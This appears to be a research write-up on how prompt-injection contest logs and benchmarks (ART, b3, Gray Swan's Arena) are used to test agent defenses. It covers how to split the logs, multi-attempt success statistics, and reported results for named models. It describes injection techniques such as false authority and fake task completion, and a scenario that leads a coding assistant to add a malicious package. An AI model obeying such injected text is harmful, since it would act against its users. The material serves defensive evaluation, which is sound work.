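The benchmark includes 272 attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's two models and 957 that succeeded against open-weight models, all of which OpenAI could use. The 44 that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 are the most likely to work on other models, but OpenAI would have them only if a player had also tried them on a model whose attacks OpenAI receives. Anthropic receives those 44, so the developer of the contest's most robust model has the best attacks for making it more robust. Sharing them more widely would help other developers, but it would also give more people access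 to working attacks.

A developer outside this group has other options. The LLMail-Inject log is public, although all its attacks are emails with much the same goal. OpenAI released the IH-Challenge tasks and the code that checks them, so a developer only has to supply an attacking model. Meta SecAlign's training code is public too. Gray Swan offers to run the full Arena benchmark for outsiders, so a small company can at least test its agent against attacks it can't train on.

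## How to test a defense with an attack log

A developer who trains an agent on part of an attack log will usually test it on the rest. How the developer splits the log determines what the test measures, because the test can't reveal a weakness that depends on something both parts share.

### One log, three splits

Suppose a contest produced 20 successful attacks by three players, who used three techniques:

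| Player (all figures invented) | False authority | Fake task completion | Fake reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose also that the agent learns to block every technique it meets in training, in any wording, and falls for every other technique.

The developer first holds out five attacks at random. The remaining 15 almost certainly include all three techniques, so the agent blocks all five test attacks, for an attack success rate of 0%.

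Next, the developer retrains the agent three times, leaving out a different player's attacks each time. Without Ana's attacks, the agent still learns about false authority from Ben's, so it blocks all eight of hers. Without Ben's, the training data contains no fake task completions, and four of his eight attacks succeed. Without Cal's, all four of his succeed. Across the three tests, 8 of the 20 attacks succeed, or 40%.

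Finally, the developer holds out one technique at a time. Each test then uses a technique the agent has never seen, so all 20 attacks succeed.

The same log and training method give a result of 0%, 40% or 100% depending on the split. The differences would be smaller with real agents, which apply some of what they learn to new techniques. A developer also needs more than one split of each kind, because holding out only Ana would have given 0% and holding out only Cal would have given 100%.

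Larger logs allow other splits:

| What the developer holds out | What the test measures | What training and test attacks still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random attacks | Resistance to new wording | People, techniques, scenarios and rules |
| People | Resistance to new attackers | Popular techniques, scenarios and rules |
| Techniques | Resistance to new ways of overriding the user | People, scenarios and rules |
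| Scenarios | Whether resistance carries over to new tasks | People, techniques and rules |
| The latest weeks or rounds | Resistance to what players try later | Many of the players and most of the rules |
| Whole games | Resistance to attacks from another source | Little except that both come from games |

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark that is split by scenario, with ten scenarios for development and 21 others for evaluation. In an open contest in March and April 2026, participants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 defenses.

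Splitting the log by time comes closest to a developer's situation, because an agent trained on past attacks will face future ones. But players in the later weeks were still attacking the old model, so their attacks can't show how people would respond to the new defense. Holding out whole games is the hardest of these tests, and it lowered the scores of Fomin's detectors considerably.

Stricter splits also leave fewer independent tests. The Arena's log has thousands of successful attacks but only 27 techniques by its organizers' count, so a test on unseen techniques has at most 27 independent cases. A developer should hold out each technique in turn and report the worst results along with the average. A developer who uses a language model to write variants of logged attacks should split the log first, or variants of the test attacks will end up in the training data.

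### How organizers turn a log into a benchmark

Contest organizers also select attacks from their logs to make benchmarks that anyone can run on a new model. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark comes from the 2025 challenge of the same name. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organizers used a stricter language-model judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each pairing of a model and a harmful behavior. This gave 4,700 attacks. If all 22 contest models contributed, the maximum across the 44 behaviors was 4,840, so most pairings must have supplied all five.

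The organizers replayed these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models misbehaved on 20% to 60% of the behaviors when given one attack per behavior, and most approached 100% when given ten.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* describes b3, a benchmark built from the trial run of Gandalf: Agent Breaker. b3 recreates the moment when the model reads the attack, without running the whole agent. Each recreation, called a "threat snapshot", contains everything the model would see at that moment, the place where the attack goes, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. In one example, a coding assistant is about to read a file of project rules, and the attacker wants it to add a malicious package to the code.

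The benchmark covers ten agents at three levels of defense, so it has 30 snapshots. The first level has a short set of standing instructions. The second has longer instructions and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third is the first level plus a second copy of the model that judges whether an attack is under way.

The game randomly assigned each of the trial's 947 players one of seven models to attack. The team reran all 10,935 successful attacks on all seven models and averaged the scores. For each snapshot, it kept the seven attacks with the highest averages, or 210 in total, about 0.1% of the log. Averaging over seven models makes the benchmark less dependent on any one model's weaknesses. But the attacks lost much of their strength when the team moved them to settings they weren't written for, so testing a new agent requires new attacks.

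To score a model, the team runs each agent's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, because a model can respond differently to the same text. That makes 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 runs. The vulnerability score is

V = (1/30) Σ_t (1/21) Σ_a (1/5) Σ_k s_k(a, t),

where s_k(a, t) is the score of attack a on its k-th run against snapshot t. If an attack scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 in its five runs, its average is 0.5. V is the average of these averages, first over the attacks on each snapshot and then over the snapshots. It isn't an attack success rate, because attacks can earn partial credit. A V of 0.34 could mean that about a third of the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them succeeded in part.

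Of the 34 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The confidence intervals reflect only how much each model's responses varied between runs, because the calculation keeps the 210 attacks fixed. In a separate check, the team selected the attacks differently and found that the ranking held and that the quality of the attacks mattered most.

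The two benchmarks gave different results on whether reasoning makes models more secure. On b3, reasoning usually improved security, except in the smallest models. On ART, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made a negligible difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. The two teams tested different models with different attacks, so a conclusion about what makes agents secure may not hold beyond the benchmark it is based on.

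### Why a benchmark score doesn't estimate risk

Attacks in b3's public data score 0.18 on average across models and levels, while the 210 selected attacks average 0.56. How vulnerable a model appears therefore depends heavily on how selectively the benchmark's designers chose attacks.

For newer models, the bias can go the other way. The benchmark's attacks were selected because they beat older models, and developers have had time to train against them. The benchmark also lacks attacks that work only on newer models, because those models weren't available when the attacks were collected.

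Suppose real attackers use technique A in 90% of their attempts and technique B in 10%. A new agent always resists A and falls for B half the time, so its true attack success rate is 5%. If the benchmark's designers collected attacks that worked on an old model, and that model fell only for A, the new agent scores 0%. If the old model fell only for B, the new agent scores 50%. Adding more attacks that worked on the same old model wouldn't bring either figure closer to 5%.

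A contest log also can't show how often criminals use each technique, how many agents will read their text, or how much damage a success would do. *Breaking Agent Backbones* acknowledges that b3 can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. Benchmarks like these are more useful for comparing models on the same attacks and for finding weaknesses to fix.

### How replayed attacks lose their value

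Replaying old attacks takes few resources, but the results become less informative over time. One reason is leakage, in which test attacks end up in a model's training data. This can happen deliberately, when a laboratory trains on attacks that contest organizers gave it, or accidentally, when a model's general training data includes a public attack log. The b3 team removed its strongest attacks from the public data, partly to make it harder for developers to tune models to the benchmark. ART's organizers planned a private leaderboard for a similar reason. When attacks are kept secret, though, outsiders can't check the results.

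To check for leakage, a developer can have someone rewrite the test attacks without changing their techniques, then confirm that the rewritten attacks still work on an older model. If the new agent resists the original attacks much better than the rewritten ones, it has probably learned the originals.

Attacks also become outdated as models improve. In mid-2025, ART attacks could elicit most of the targeted misbehaviors from nearly every tested agent within 100 tries. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported that Anthropic stopped using the benchmark about a year later because its Claude models had almost saturated it. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

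A developer can still make good use of old attacks by treating them as the first of three tests, in order of cost:

1. Replay the logged attacks. Any success reveals a known weakness, which the developer can fix before paying for further tests. A perfect score is only a reason to continue.
2. Have an automated attacker write new attacks against the finished defense and revise them after each failure. The attacker should not be the one that produced the training attacks, or the agent may have learned its habits.
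3. Pay people who contributed nothing to the log to attack the agent with and without the defense, so that the developer can measure how much effort the defense adds.

NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, makes a similar argument for the last step. It considers contests particularly valuable for models that increasingly resist known static attacks, because they let evaluators study what dedicated human attackers find.

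### How the number of attempts changes the result

In all three tests, the result depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the Arena, players succeeded in 0.5% of their chats with Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of 20 and none succeed in the other 19. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario now has only about a 5% chance of success, because repeated attempts don't help in the other 19. Jain and colleagues found large differences between scenarios when they ran a basic attacker 50 times in each of 21. It succeeded more than 70%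 of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded.

Attackers learn from failure, so their later attempts may be better than earlier ones. The formula can therefore also understate the danger to a target that has a weakness.

In the Arena, the differences between targets seem to have mattered more. Players made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across all 41 scenarios, or roughly 290 per scenario. If the attempts had been independent, players would have broken about 77% of the scenarios, or 31, but they broke at most 17.

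Tests of Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The table combines results from replayed ART attacks, reported by The Decoder, with results from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. The system card's figures come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which revised its attacks on coding agents.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Number of attempts allowed | Observed success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
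|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART replays | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| ART replays | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Shade, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Shade, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100 or 200. No formula can convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for many, so a developer has to measure both.

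The same system card shows that a defense can look effective against a single attempt but fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In a test of computer-use agents, extra safeguards cut Shade's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% on one attempt. With 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them.

That last increase is probably chance. All the 200-attempt rates in the computer-use test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 targets. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was never broken in this test, and Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated. But if there were 14 targets, zero successes is still consistent with Shade being able to break up to 19% of similar targets.

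### What zero successes can establish

A developer who replays 1,000 attacks and sees none succeed can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 0.3%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%.

The limit applies only to attacks of the kind in the replay, and only if the 1,000 attacks are an independent random sample of that kind. If they are rewordings of 20 templates, the developer has effectively tested 20 attacks, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 14% of templates. The calculation gives no limit for techniques missing from the log. GPT-5.6's perfect score on replayed Arena attacks has the same limitation.

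Even at a true success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Measuring security and the cost to users together

None of these attack tests shows whether the defended agent is still useful. *Breaking Agent Backbones* leaves usefulness out of b3 and recommends measuring it separately. Pfister and colleagues, who studied the original Gandalf password game, instead propose a measure that combines security and usefulness.

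They count whole sessions, not single messages. An attacker's session consists of all of one player's attempts at one level, and the defense succeeds only if every attempt fails. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of these sessions in which the attacker never succeeds. An ordinary user's session counts as completed only if the defense blocks none of the user's messages, and the session completion rate (SCR) is the share of sessions completed. The combined score is

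(1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much the developer cares about ordinary users compared with security.

Suppose one defense has an AFR of 90% and an SCR of 99%, while a stricter one has 97% and 90%. If λ is 0.5, the milder defense scores higher, at 94.5% against 93.5%. A bank might choose a λ of 0.2, in which case the stricter defense scores higher, at 95.6% against 91.8%.

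Small error rates look more serious when counted per session. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would interrupt about 18% of 20-message sessions, assuming its errors are independent.

An attack log also lets developers test defenses that respond to repeated attacks. Suppose a filter flags 60% of an attacker's messages, 2% get through and succeed, and the other 38% get through but fail. With 100 attempts, the attacker would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the system ends the session at the third flag, that chance falls to about 9%. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the same rule would end only about one in 1,000 ordinary 20-message sessions.

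Pfister and colleagues tested this rule on attacks that had got past all of Gandalf's ordinary defenses. Ending the session after three flags stopped 75% of them but also reduced the share of ordinary sessions completed. They had to build those ordinary sessions by combining unrelated prompts, so the effect on real users could differ. For example, someone who writes about security for a living might trigger three flags in a few minutes.

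Their results also show a drawback that the SCR doesn't measure. When they gave the chatbot strict instructions to protect its password, its answers to ordinary requests became shorter and changed in content, even when it didn't refuse. For most defenses, the SCR also differed greatly between 1,000 general requests and 60 harmless ones that the team wrote to resemble attacks, so a developer should measure it with messages from the application's own users.

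The measure needs some changes for agents. Someone who plants an injection in a web page or email has no session for the system to end, although a company can block the page or the sender. For ordinary users, the share of tasks completed is more informative than the share of sessions without a block, because an agent can fail at a task without blocking anything.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic makes the most detailed use of contest logs in its system cards. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Gray Swan replayed ART attacks that had transferred especially well between models. Anthropic warned that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security, and also added the tests with Shade and a separate adaptive test of its browser extension.

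A newer benchmark had replaced ART by July 2026, when Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and that it contains 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder gives success rates after 15 attempts of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, so the new benchmark may soon be too easy as well.

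The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the newer model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer to covering the full sequence of tests. It lists external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find.

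OpenAI relies more on automated attackers. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes checking that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing, then attacking it again with OpenAI's latest automated attackers. This is a sensible use of old attacks because it tests whether earlier fixes still work and doesn't treat the result as evidence of how the model handles new attacks.

OpenAI's figures also show why developers should report direct and indirect attacks separately. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests were the same, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter between the two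 models, from 3.77% to 2.87%.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replayed the Arena's attacks and also tested new ones. The security company PromptArmor (not the defense of the same name) claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but the claim fits the pattern of new attacks succeeding where old ones fail.

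The next large source of human attacks is Indirect Prompt Injection Black, the $300,000 contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026. Its last scenarios were due on November 2, and Gray Swan had apparently not published results by early December. Fredrikson told Kahn that all models on the public Arena have guardrails, so the success rates may not be comparable with those from the 2025 contest, whose organizers asked vendors to switch off separate filters. The new attacks will be most useful for testing models that finished training before the contest began. If the sponsors receive the attacks, as developers did in 2025, they may train later models on them.
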